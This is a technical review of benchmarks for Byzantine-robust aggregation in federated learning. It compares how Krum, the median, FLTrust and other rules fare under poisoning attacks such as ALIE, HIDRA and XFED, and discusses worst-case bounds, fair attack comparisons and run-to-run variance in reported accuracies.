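| Median | 78.8% | 44.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 67.5% | 58.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 63.3% | 59.4% | 17.1% | 10.0% |

Krum and the median failed on the uneven split even when every client was honest. Krum returns a single client's update, which carries information only about the classes that client holds. Li and colleagues advise caution with Krum, the median and the geometric median on highly non-IID data.

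The trimmed mean seems to avoid this problem, probably only because the server received the true number of attackers, zero, and trimmed nothing. This would explain why its accuracy on MNIST without an attack equals the plain mean's to two decimal places in all four combinations of split and procedure. When the server did trim, with five attackers present, accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 fell to 10% even under the weak IPM attack, which lowered the plain mean's accuracy by less than two points. Trimming itself may have caused most of the trimmed mean's drop.

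The study also introduced an aggregator called ClippedClustering. It shortens long updates to the median length seen so far, groups the updates by direction and averages the larger group. It defended against more of the attacks than the other rules did, but ALIE still reduced accuracy to 10% on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD.

### FLPoison and its averages

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2025 benchmark and released their software as FLPoison. Eight of its 15 attacks are model poisoning, and the other seven are data poisoning or backdoors. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-18, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10. Under FedSGD, 24 of 50 clients were malicious, compared with 4 of 20 under FedOpt, their name for FedAvg with model differences. The table shows accuracy for five of their 18 aggregators, averaged over the model poisoning attacks.

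| Setting | Mean | Krum | Median | DnC | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD, IID | 71.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, FedSGD, Dirichlet | 47.0% | 45.5% | 52.3% | 66.1% | 88.3% |
| MNIST, FedOpt, IID | 75.1% | 72.0% | 85.9% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, FedOpt, Dirichlet | 56.5% | 45.8% | 59.7% | 74.5% | 90.8% |
| **MNIST, average** | 62.4% | 58.4% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 92.0% |
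| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, IID | 57.4% | 65.8% | 71.4% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, Dirichlet | 51.1% | 43.9% | 61.0% | 52.3% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, IID | 63.5% | 73.7% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, Dirichlet | 56.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| **CIFAR-10, average** | 57.2% | 60.2% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 72.0% |

These averages seem to include the run without an attack. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy by attack, averaged over aggregators, and the two sets of figures match only if that run is included. For IID MNIST under FedSGD, both sets average 77.9% with the clean run, while the eight attacks alone average 75.5%. Including the clean run raises the averages of weak rules most. If the plain mean reached about 97% on MNIST without an attack, its average under attack was about 58%, not 62.4%.

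Some averages also cover fewer combinations than others. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the dataset, and DeepSight's CIFAR-10 average covers three of the four combinations.

Zhang and colleagues rank Gaussian noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack as the most effective overall, ahead of Min-Max and Min-Sum. Random noise surprisingly beats an optimised attack, which may be partly because the ranking averages over aggregators. Under noise, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.3%. The average would be almost the same if six of the 17 aggregators with results had fallen to 10% and the other eleven had stayed at 72%. An attack can therefore rank high by defeating only the weakest aggregators.

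The learning-rate schedule may also favour noise attacks. Zhang and colleagues divide the rate by 100 halfway through training and by 100 again at 80%. In their description of FedSGD, a client's update is already scaled by the learning rate, so honest updates shrink a hundredfold at the halfway point. Noise with a fixed spread stays the same size, while attacks that copy the statistics of honest updates shrink with them.

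### Why can Krum do worse than the plain mean?

In FLPoison, six robust aggregators had a lower average than the plain mean on MNIST: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, RFA and bucketing. The fraction of malicious clients explains much of Krum's lower average.

With 50 clients and $f = 24$, Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its 24 nearest neighbours. Suppose all malicious clients send the same vector. Each has 23 copies at distance zero, so its score is the squared distance to just one honest update. An honest client has to add up 24 distances. If honest updates lie a distance $d$ from one another and the malicious vector lies $D$ from each of them, Krum selects the malicious vector whenever

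$$D^2 < 24\,d^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D < 4.9\,d.$$

The attacker can thus place its update almost five times as far from the honest updates as they are from each other. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, a malicious update has only three other copies and needs 11 honest neighbours. The condition becomes $11D^2 < 14d^2$, or $D < 1.13\,d$, so the malicious update must stay much closer to the honest ones.

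When Krum selects a malicious update, that update becomes the whole aggregate, whereas plain averaging would mix it with the honest ones. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) leaves Krum out of its comparison on the grounds that one wrong selection makes accuracy collapse to near zero.

How much an attack harms Krum depends on which update Krum selects. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on non-IID MNIST with FedSGD, ALIE raised Krum's accuracy from 78.6% to 93.8% and the geometric median's from 57.6% to 93.7%. Both rules had probably returned the malicious vector, which lies a modest distance from the average of all honest clients. On such uneven data, that vector was a better update than any single honest client's.

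Krum also does much better against the plain mean in Li and colleagues' benchmark than in the other, where it trails by 4 points. Averaged over their six attacks, both splits and both procedures, Krum's accuracy on MNIST is 84.2% and the plain mean's is 56.4%, a lead of 28 points.

The choice of attacks accounts for much of this. The strong IPM attack and Gaussian noise reduce the mean's accuracy to about 10%, while Krum usually rejects them easily. Without those two attacks, Krum's lead in the 2023 results shrinks from 28 points to 3.5 (82.8% against 79.3%). FLPoison also includes noise, but adds the Fang attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum, which were designed to get past distance-based rules. The ranking of Krum and the mean therefore depends on the mix of crude and subtle attacks in the benchmark.

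*LiBRA* compares defences using only attacks that work when there is no defence, because otherwise there is nothing to resist. Eleven of its twelve combinations of dataset, model and attack pass this test. The test prevents harmless attacks from inflating every aggregator's average, but it can also exclude attacks that harm only the aggregators meant to replace the mean. The weak IPM attack barely affects the mean and would probably fail the test, yet it lowered the median's accuracy by 34 points on IID CIFAR-10. An operator deciding whether to replace the mean needs to know about such attacks.

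### What does FLTrust gain from clean data?

FLTrust has the highest average on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its lead comes mostly from uneven data. With the Dirichlet split under FedSGD, it leads DnC by 22 points on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. With the IID split, DnC is within 0.3 points of FLTrust under FedSGD and ahead of it under FedOpt.

When clients hold data from different classes, honest clients may cause most of the variation that DnC treats as suspicious. FLTrust can keep an unusual honest update if it points in roughly the same direction as the server's own update.

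FLPoison gives the server data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case. None of its 18 aggregators ignores the clients and trains only on the server's clean data. Such a baseline would show how much of FLTrust's 92.0% on MNIST the server could have achieved alone and how much comes from filtering the clients' updates well. The gap between FLTrust and this baseline could be small on MNIST, because a model can learn digits from few examples, and larger on CIFAR-10.

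DnC also has an advantage, because it uses a value of $f$ from the server. The top two rules in the FLPoison averages therefore both use information that the median doesn't need. Of the five rules in the table, the median is the best that needs neither clean data nor a value of $f$.

FLTrust loses its lead when the attacks are backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over the seven data poisoning attacks was 46.3% with FLTrust, 9.0% with Krum and 8.6% with Multi-Krum. A backdoored update can point in much the same direction as the server's because the malicious client also trains on the ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum, among other rules, against data poisoning, although it did poorly against model poisoning.

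### ALIE gives opposite results

In FLPoison, ALIE is one of the strongest attacks on MNIST and one of the weakest on CIFAR-10. Averaged over aggregators and settings, it lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues, however, found ALIE to be more effective on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The table gives accuracies under FedSGD, averaged over aggregators in the first two rows and for the plain mean in the last two.

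| Benchmark and split | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ALIE | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, IID | 96.9% | 88.7% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Dirichlet 0.5 | 93.7% | 31.6% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Li and colleagues, IID | 97.1% | 97.0% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Dirichlet 0.1 | 96.7% | 96.1% | 81.2% | 10.0% |

Most robust aggregation rules did no better than the mean in the 2023 CIFAR-10 runs. With the IID split, only an unclipped version of the clustering rule stayed accurate, at 77.5%.

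Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's weak results on CIFAR-10 to the formula for its shift $z$, which they say gives values that are too small and need manual tuning. But the formula uses only the numbers of clients and attackers, which were the same for both datasets, so a small $z$ can't by itself explain why the attack worked on one and not the other.

ALIE shifts each parameter by $z$ standard deviations, so it does more harm when honest updates vary more. Li and colleagues expected more variation on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and they tested this explanation by changing the batch size, since larger batches make gradients less noisy. With FedSGD and IID data, all the aggregators became more robust to ALIE as the batches grew. The attack was also nearly harmless on IID CIFAR-10 under FedAvg, where the mean fell only from 80.2% to 78.1%. They suggest that taking several local steps reduces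 the variation.

This explains the 2023 results well, but it makes those of Zhang and colleagues more puzzling. The length of training could account for part of the difference on CIFAR-10. ALIE pushes a little in the same direction every round, so its effect depends on how far the model can move in total. Adding up the learning rates over all rounds gives a rough measure:

- **Li and colleagues:** 2,000 × 0.1 + 3,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.025 = 375
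- **Zhang and colleagues:** 400 × 0.01 + 240 × 0.0001 + 160 × 0.000001 ≈ 4

The first total is about 93 times the second. Zhang and colleagues also used momentum of 0.9, which can enlarge steps up to tenfold, but that would still leave a ninefold difference. Their ResNet-18 may have stopped learning before ALIE could do much harm.

On MNIST, the attack itself was much stronger in FLPoison, where $z$ was 1.43 under FedSGD. For the 5 malicious clients out of 20 in the 2023 study, the same formula gives $z = 0.25$ and the older formula gives $z = 0.52$. Under plain averaging, the attack therefore moves the aggregate by 0.69 standard deviations in FLPoison and by 0.06 to 0.13 in the 2023 study.

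None of these explanations accounts for the result on IID MNIST under FedOpt, where average accuracy fell from 98.5% to 53.1% even though $z$ should be only 0.16 and the shift under averaging only 0.03. Either honest updates varied far more than in the 2023 runs or the code used a different value of $z$. Zhang and colleagues keep the settings of each attack in their published code, so someone could check by rerunning this configuration and recording the shift and the spread of honest updates in every round.

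### The same name can hide a different rule

Zhang and colleagues tried to follow each method's original settings closely, but in some cases this was impossible. Bulyan can't run as defined with 24 attackers among 50 clients, so the 69.8% listed for it on IID MNIST under FedSGD is weak evidence about the original rule. *LiBRA* handles this problem by giving Bulyan 12 clients per round instead of 10, while keeping the number of malicious clients at two. That satisfies Bulyan's requirement of at least $4f + 3 = 11$ clients but lowers the malicious fraction from 20% to 16.7%, so Bulyan has a slightly easier test than the other rules.

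Bucketing is another case. It has the lowest average of all in FLPoison, 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10, while Erbani and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues used it with Krum, a combination that requires $2f + 2 < n/S$, where $S$ is the number of updates in a bucket. Even with buckets of two, neither of their set-ups meets this condition:

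| Set-up | $2f + 2$ | $n/S$ with buckets of two | Buckets with at least one malicious client, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, 24 of 50 malicious | 50 | 25 | 18.4 of 25 |
| FedOpt, 4 of 20 malicious | 10 | 10 | 3.7 of 10 |

Under FedSGD, pairing clients at random would put malicious updates in about three quarters of the buckets, leaving Krum without the honest majority it needs. Erbani and colleagues had 4 attackers among 17 clients and averaged their results over four aggregators, so the two results don't contradict each other.

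According to *BackFed*, the official code of several backdoor attacks contains bugs that inflate their reported performance. A new benchmark that reuses this code copies the bugs too, and one that fixes them may seem to show that the attacks have become weaker. The finding concerns only backdoor attacks, but researchers also reuse code for untargeted attacks. Agreement between two benchmarks is therefore better evidence if they don't share code.

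### ByzFL and the worst case

Two software packages now make such comparisons easier to repeat. Li and Ngai released Blades with other colleagues in 2024. It includes the optimised attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, which the 2023 study lacked. González and colleagues released the ByzFL library in 2025. They describe Blades as code for reproducing one paper and not designed for others to extend, though they are judging a competing package.

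ByzFL offers ten robust aggregators, including Multi-Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping, and four forms of pre-aggregation. Users can run the aggregators and attacks on any set of vectors without training a model, so they can quickly check an implementation on a small example before spending days on a full grid of experiments. The library can also split the data using a similarity parameter $\gamma$, where $\gamma = 0$ makes the data highly uneven across clients.

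The ByzFL paper reports almost no results and does not rank aggregators. Its one example uses the trimmed mean with clipping and nearest neighbour mixing, with 10 honest and 2 malicious clients at $\gamma = 0$. This combination did well under the optimised ALIE attack but poorly under the other two attacks plotted.

ByzFL's more important contribution to benchmarking is its worst-case score. FLPoison averages over attacks, but an attacker can choose which one to use, so the worst case is closer to what a defender should worry about. The table shows the difference this makes, using the 2023 accuracies for IID CIFAR-10 under FedAvg, with the average and minimum taken over the six attacks. ByzFL itself would take the highest accuracy during each run before finding the minimum.

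| Aggregator | Average over attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| ClippedClustering | 75.8% | 63.1% |
| Median | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Krum | 69.5% | 54.5% |
| Geometric median | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 42.3% | 10.0% |

ClippedClustering has the highest average accuracy, but the median has the best worst-case accuracy. The geometric median's average of 58.5% looks mediocre but usable, yet sign flipping reduced its accuracy to chance. Worst-case accuracy also depends less on the mix of attacks, because adding five more harmless attacks would change every average in the table but none of the minimums.

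### Which findings recur?

The most consistent finding is that uneven data makes defence harder. Zhang and colleagues write that all their defences did better against model poisoning on IID data. Their table has a few exceptions on CIFAR-10, such as RFA under FedOpt, which scored 67.6% on the IID split and 69.6% on the uneven Dirichlet split. Elsewhere, uneven data often lowered scores by a large margin. Li and colleagues also found that it made defence harder for every aggregator they tested.

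Robust rules also do worse than plain averaging in several independent set-ups. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, with 40% attackers on MNIST, the geometric median reached about 88% and plain averaging reached 92.9%. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* reports that plain averaging was competitive under ALIE but collapsed under several other attacks. Plain averaging isn't safe, because it fails in every benchmark that includes large malicious updates, but it is still needed as a baseline to show whether a defence helped.

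No classical aggregation rule performs best against every attack. In *Compression Footprints*, Bulyan was strong on CIFAR-10 under the Sine attack but much weaker under several attacks that take distances into account. Krum's ranking varies even more from one benchmark to another.

The effect of local training is less settled. Both benchmarks conclude that robust aggregators do better when clients take several steps per round. But FLPoison changed the malicious fraction along with the training procedure, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Its test of different fractions doesn't help, because it averages the two procedures together. Li and colleagues kept the fraction at 25%, which makes their evidence stronger. Even in their results, the effect of local training depends on the data. Without any attack, mean aggregation on non-IID CIFAR-10 reached 81.2% with FedSGD and only 63.4%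 with FedAvg.

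## What does surviving a fixed set of attacks show?

ByzFL's worst-case score covers only the attacks in an experiment, but a real attacker can also use ones that nobody has published. Let $S$ be the set of attacks tried, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks that the assumptions about the attacker allow, and $\text{acc}(a)$ the accuracy under attack $a$. Then

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{acc}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in S} \text{acc}(a).$$

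The lowest accuracy measured across a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. If it is 65%, the true worst case is 65% or lower. If ten more attacks do no more damage, the bound stays at 65%, but a single stronger attack could still lower it to 10%. These bounds also can't rank aggregators by their true worst cases, because one aggregator may have a bound of 65% and a true worst case of 20%, while another has a bound of 60% and a true worst case of 55%.

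Strictly, the bound applies to accuracy averaged over many runs. If six attacks each leave the model at 70% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the lowest result from running each attack once will average about 67.5%. Rerunning the worst attack with new seeds corrects this underestimate.

In 2019, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* found that data poisoning had limited success against Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median. Anyone who tested only data poisoning could have concluded that all four were robust. The same paper introduced the Fang attack, which did much more damage.

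### How one new attack moves the bound

The malicious clients in *XFED* do not collude, and they know neither the aggregator nor any other client's updates. The table gives the lowest accuracy under the earlier attacks tested in the paper, then the lowest after adding the two versions of XFED. All runs have 20% malicious clients and IID data. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise.

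| Aggregator | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 80.3% → 80.3% | 62.0% → 62.0% | 44.2% → 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 82.7% → 82.1% | 73.1% → 73.1% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| ClippedClustering | 70.5% → 14.0% | 74.1% → 63.9% | 60.9% → 17.8% |
| FLAME | 59.3% → 14.1% | 63.6% → 16.0% | 22.1% → 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.2% → 87.2% | 75.0% → 75.0% | 70.8% → 70.8% |

On CIFAR-10, ClippedClustering was 17 points ahead of the median before XFED and 26 points behind it afterwards. The median's bound didn't change because earlier attacks had already done more damage. XFED lowered the median's accuracy by 26.1 points, compared with 34.6 for the Fang attack and 38.2 for PoisonedFL. The XFED paper's claim that its attack outperforms the others in almost all cases is therefore too strong for the median.

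Some of the Fashion-MNIST figures also need checking. Thirteen of the accuracy drops for earlier attacks match, to two decimals, those for a different set-up in the same results table, although the clean accuracies differ. These duplicates include the drops that determine the Fashion-MNIST results above for the median and Multi-Krum.

Even if further attacks leave the bound unchanged, it is only an upper bound on robustness, because an untested attack could do more damage. *XFED* recommends Multi-Krum when the server has no root dataset and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. In its tests on these three datasets, Multi-Krum never lost more than 23 points of accuracy. But Mozaffari and colleagues optimised their attack against the aggregator and lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 49 points with only about 10% malicious clients.

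FLTrust did best on all three datasets. But *XFED* reports that a more biased class mix in the root dataset lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9% on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions.

### What does a theorem add?

A theorem covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including untried ones, and gives a lower bound on performance under those attacks. Experiments give an upper bound on worst-case performance, so the true worst case lies between the two bounds.

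Most theorems about aggregators limit how far the aggregate can lie from the honest mean. They don't directly say how accurate the trained model will be. Certified defences do give a floor for accuracy, but at a price. Ensemble FL, which Khan and colleagues include in their survey, builds a model from every group of $k$ clients and returns the label that most of these models choose. A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups it belongs to. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the share of groups without any is

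$$\binom{80}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k},$$

which is 80% for $k=1$, 64% for $k=2$, 51% for $k=3$ and 40% for $k=4$. Groups can therefore contain at most three clients if the unaffected models are to hold a majority. Even then, nearly all of the unaffected models must agree before the label is certain. Models trained on so few clients' data will usually be less accurate, especially with a non-IID split.

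Bounds on the aggregate also have limits, partly because honest clients differ. Suppose eight clients send 0, two send 1, and the server knows that two of the ten are malicious. If the malicious clients sent the 1s, the honest mean is 0. If they sent two of the 0s, the honest mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so every rule must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. This unavoidable error grows in proportion to the difference between the clients.

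Theorems about robust aggregators either assume IID data or include an error term that grows with the differences between clients. Li and colleagues found that some aggregators failed on non-IID data even without attackers. This does not contradict any theorem, because the theorems' assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

The number of parameters matters too. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the largest error that different aggregators allow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the malicious-client fraction, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

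$$\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma \;\text{ for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median,} \qquad \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma \;\text{ for Filtering and No-Regret.}$$

For a model with 1.7 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,300, so the first bound is too loose to be useful. The second bound can also depend on the model's size, through $\sigma$. Suppose 100 honest updates vary independently with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. Each update then lies about $1{,}300s$ from their average. The variance along the line from the average to any one update is at least about $(1{,}300s)^2/100$, so $\sigma$ is at least about $130s$.

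The omitted constant also matters. If it were 2, the second bound at 20% malicious clients would be $0.89\sigma$. The honest mean is often shorter than that late in training, so an aggregate could satisfy the bound and still point the wrong way.

### HIDRA and the gap between theorem and code

Filtering and No-Regret, like DnC, remove or down-weight updates that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation. The standard calculation uses a $d \times d$ covariance matrix, which would take about 11.6 terabytes for $d$ = 1.7 million parameters, so practical versions process the parameters in chunks, here of 1,000 each.

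The bound then holds for each chunk but not for the whole update. If each of $c$ chunks has an error of length $b$, the total error has length $b\sqrt{c}$. With 1,700 chunks, the total error is 41 times as long as the error in a single chunk.

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, on these chunked versions. They trained convolutional networks with FedAvg on IID data from 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points.

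| Dataset | Filtering, full knowledge | Filtering, partial knowledge | No-Regret, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 | not run |

Choudhary and colleagues didn't run No-Regret on CIFAR-10 because training one model would have taken several days. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same set-up, so a test limited to those attacks would have seemed to confirm the theorem. However, they ran one of the earlier attacks for only 20 training iterations because the aggregators took so long to remove its updates.

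Twenty per cent was also more than HIDRA needed on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy already fell by 74 points with 5% malicious clients.

The theorem never applied to the chunked calculation as a whole, so HIDRA does not disprove it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental, but their case is weaker when there are few clients. With 100 updates, the server can compute the direction of greatest variance from a 100 × 100 matrix of inner products. This takes about $n^2 d$, or 17 billion, multiplications, roughly as much work as Krum does to compute its distances. Filtering might therefore run on whole updates in a small federation, but HIDRA's effect on that version has not yet been measured.

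### Attacks designed for the defence under test

Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence against both strong existing attacks and adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence. They did this for FLDetector, which had caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under the Fang attack.

Their adaptive test covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both training procedures and four fractions of malicious clients from 5% to 20%, for a total of 24 combinations. FLDetector missed every malicious client in 12 of them. Under FedAvg, it missed all malicious clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at every fraction, and at least two thirds of them on CIFAR-10.

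It did best on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, where it caught all the attackers at attacker fractions of 5% and 10%, but also flagged 21% and 37% of the honest clients. Khan and colleagues write that only one combination missed no attackers, but their table shows these two.

These are detection errors, not accuracy losses. An update can evade a detector by closely resembling an honest client's update, in which case it does little harm. To show how much evasion matters, researchers would need to report the trained model's accuracy under the same attack.

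Newer aggregators have proved similarly vulnerable. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked several that use newer forms of clipping or filtering. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy under centred clipping fell from 84% to 40% on Fashion-MNIST and from 66% to 11% on CIFAR-10. But MDAM, which averages the most tightly grouped client momentums, withstood the attack on Fashion-MNIST with 5% to 10% malicious clients.

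In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) also found that centred clipping failed completely under one attack, which exploits the momentum the rule relies on. No existing defence did best against every attack in their tests, which used 30 clients and non-IID data, including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They therefore proposed a hybrid in which the server tries several aggregators each round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 clean examples. This avoided severe failures under the attacks they had tested. They then designed a new attack against this defence. When 30% to 50% of clients were malicious, the new attack lowered accuracy by up to 15 points more than the earlier ones. Inner product manipulation may still do more damage against Krum and the trimmed mean.

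A defence that survives attacks one at a time may still fail when they are combined. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a clustering defence called FreqFed resisted inner product manipulation and a backdoor attack separately, but failed when half of the malicious clients used one and half used the other. Six attacks make 15 such pairs, and varying the proportions or switching attacks between rounds adds more combinations. Mixing doesn't always help the attacker, though. For example, another defence lost less accuracy to mixtures than to the backdoor attack alone.

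A benchmark can also leave a whole type of weakness untested. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that most defences assume densely grouped gradients are more likely to be honest, and that this assumption can make them vulnerable. If every attack in a benchmark sends obvious outliers, all defences that share the assumption can pass.

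### When is a comparison fair?

Attacks with access to different information aren't directly comparable. *XFED* gives the ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Fang attacks access to the updates of all compromised clients, and also gives the Fang attack knowledge of the aggregator. If one of them does more damage than the XFED attack, the extra information could be the reason.

An attacker with more information than XFED needs can ignore the extra information and run XFED, so the accuracy measured under XFED is also an upper bound on accuracy against better-informed attackers who control the same clients. Where XFED does more damage than ALIE or Min-Max, those attacks make poor use of their extra information.

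Researchers may also run a competing attack in conditions that don't suit it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that PoisonedFL breaks eight defences. In the MNIST experiments in *XFED*, PoisonedFL reduced the performance of FLAME, ClippedClustering and FreqFed by only 4 to 7 points. The set-ups differ, so both results may be correct, but people who propose an attack have little incentive to tune the attacks they compare it with.

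Defences can also have an unfair advantage. If researchers choose a threshold after seeing how it performs under six attacks, good results under those six partly reflect the tuning. They could tune on three and test on the other three, but that still wouldn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. Yue and colleagues point out that even defences requiring no explicit information about the attack often rely on hidden assumptions about it. For instance, a rule that filters updates by length relies on attackers changing the length.

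The side that adapts last also has an advantage. The PoisonedFL paper designs new defences against its own attack, then adapts the attack and breaks them. If the evaluation had ended before that adaptation, the defences would have looked successful.

A fairer test would fix the defence's settings first, then give the attacker the code and a set amount of computing time. Every defence should face the same search effort, since the lowest accuracy found can only fall as researchers try more attacks. A defence tested against 50 attack variants may look worse than one tested against five simply because researchers have examined it more closely. Researchers should report how many variants they tried, including those that failed.

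Yue and colleagues present a worst case in which the attacker has access to all clients' data and the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. The test is useful for that purpose, although a common objection to such tests is that they assume an unrealistically powerful attacker. Extra knowledge makes damaging updates easier to find, and an attacker without it may still be able to exploit a weakness found this way.

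Researchers can test how much an attack depends on seeing the honest clients' updates by rerunning it without that access. When Choudhary and colleagues did this with HIDRA against Filtering, the drop in accuracy on MNIST hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the drop depended on that access, which a real attacker might not have.

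## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Suppose the trimmed mean finishes at 75% accuracy under an attack and the median finishes at 76%. The median may be the better aggregator, or it may have had better luck. Luck enters an experiment in several places, and each kind shows up only if the experimenter changes the thing that causes it:

| Source of variation | What the experimenter would have to change |
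|---|---|
| Test images | The images that measure accuracy |
| Seed | Starting parameters, order of batches, sampling of clients, the attack's noise |
| Data split | Which training images each client holds |
| Malicious clients | Which clients the attacker controls |
| Tuning | The learning rate, thresholds and other settings |
| Datasets | The task itself |

Most error bars in the literature cover one or two of these.

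### Test images

The first source is the easiest to calculate. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the test set holds $m$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

The standard error is 0.43 points at 75% accuracy on 10,000 images, so the measured accuracy will usually be within about 0.85 points of what the model would score on an endless supply of similar images. At 98% accuracy, the standard error is 0.14 points. At 75% accuracy on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Khan and colleagues used, it is 0.61 points.

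The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent, and correlated errors would make the true uncertainty larger. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) checked the formula against repeated resampling of the data in three classification tasks, including CIFAR-10, and found a reasonably good fit.

Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than if their accuracies were independent, because both classify many of the same images correctly. Suppose the median's model alone classifies 600 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the trimmed mean's model alone classifies another 500 correctly. The difference is 1 point, and its standard error is √1,100/10,000, or 0.33 points, compared with 0.61 if the accuracies were treated as independent. The one-point lead is therefore fairly solid evidence that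 the median's model is better than the trimmed mean's model.

But the formula treats both trained models as fixed, while a reader wants to know about the aggregators used to train them. Training again with another seed would produce two different models and might change which aggregator scores higher. The standard error doesn't include this variation, or anything else below the first row of the table.

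### How much do results vary between runs?

Accuracy varies with the random seed even without an attack. *FedGPS* (2025), a paper on training with uneven data, repeated its CIFAR-10 experiments with three seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the sampling of clients. Accuracy varied by 2 points or more in some scenarios. On BreastMNIST, a small set of ultrasound images, *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (2025) reported standard deviations of up to 8 points over five seeds.

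Attacks can make the spread much larger, because the same attack may succeed in some runs and fail in others. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports 875 backdoor experiments, mostly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With four attackers using the same trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 87.0% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over five seeds. With the trigger split into pieces on MNIST, it was 36.0% with a standard deviation of 49.2 points. Two runs at 90% and three at zero would give almost exactly those figures. In that case no run would be close to the 36% mean, and a reader would need the five separate results.

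The data split is another source of variation between runs. Random IID splits of the images are much alike, but each Dirichlet draw creates a different set of clients. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) shows the effect on language models. Moving from IID data to a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 hardly changed the average final loss, but raised its standard deviation between seeds from at most 0.0016 to at least 0.018. If image classifiers behave similarly, three seeds that suffice on IID data may be far too few on uneven data.

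When data is split unevenly across clients, accuracy also depends on which clients are malicious. If the attacker controls the clients that hold most of CIFAR-10's truck images, the honest clients have few to learn from, and accuracy drops even if the aggregator rejects every malicious update. If an experiment keeps one split and always makes the first 20 clients malicious, every run tests the same assignment, and running more seeds doesn't show how much the result depends on it.

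### What an error bar covers

With $k$ runs whose standard deviation is $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\text{mean} \pm t_k \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $t_k$ is larger when there are few runs, since $s$ is then itself a rough estimate. For a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval is ±5.0 points with three runs, ±2.5 with five and ±1.4 with ten. Three runs therefore say little about a difference of 2 points.

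A "±2" in a table could be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. With five runs, these correspond to 95% intervals of ±2.5, ±5.6 and ±2 points respectively, so the caption has to specify which one.

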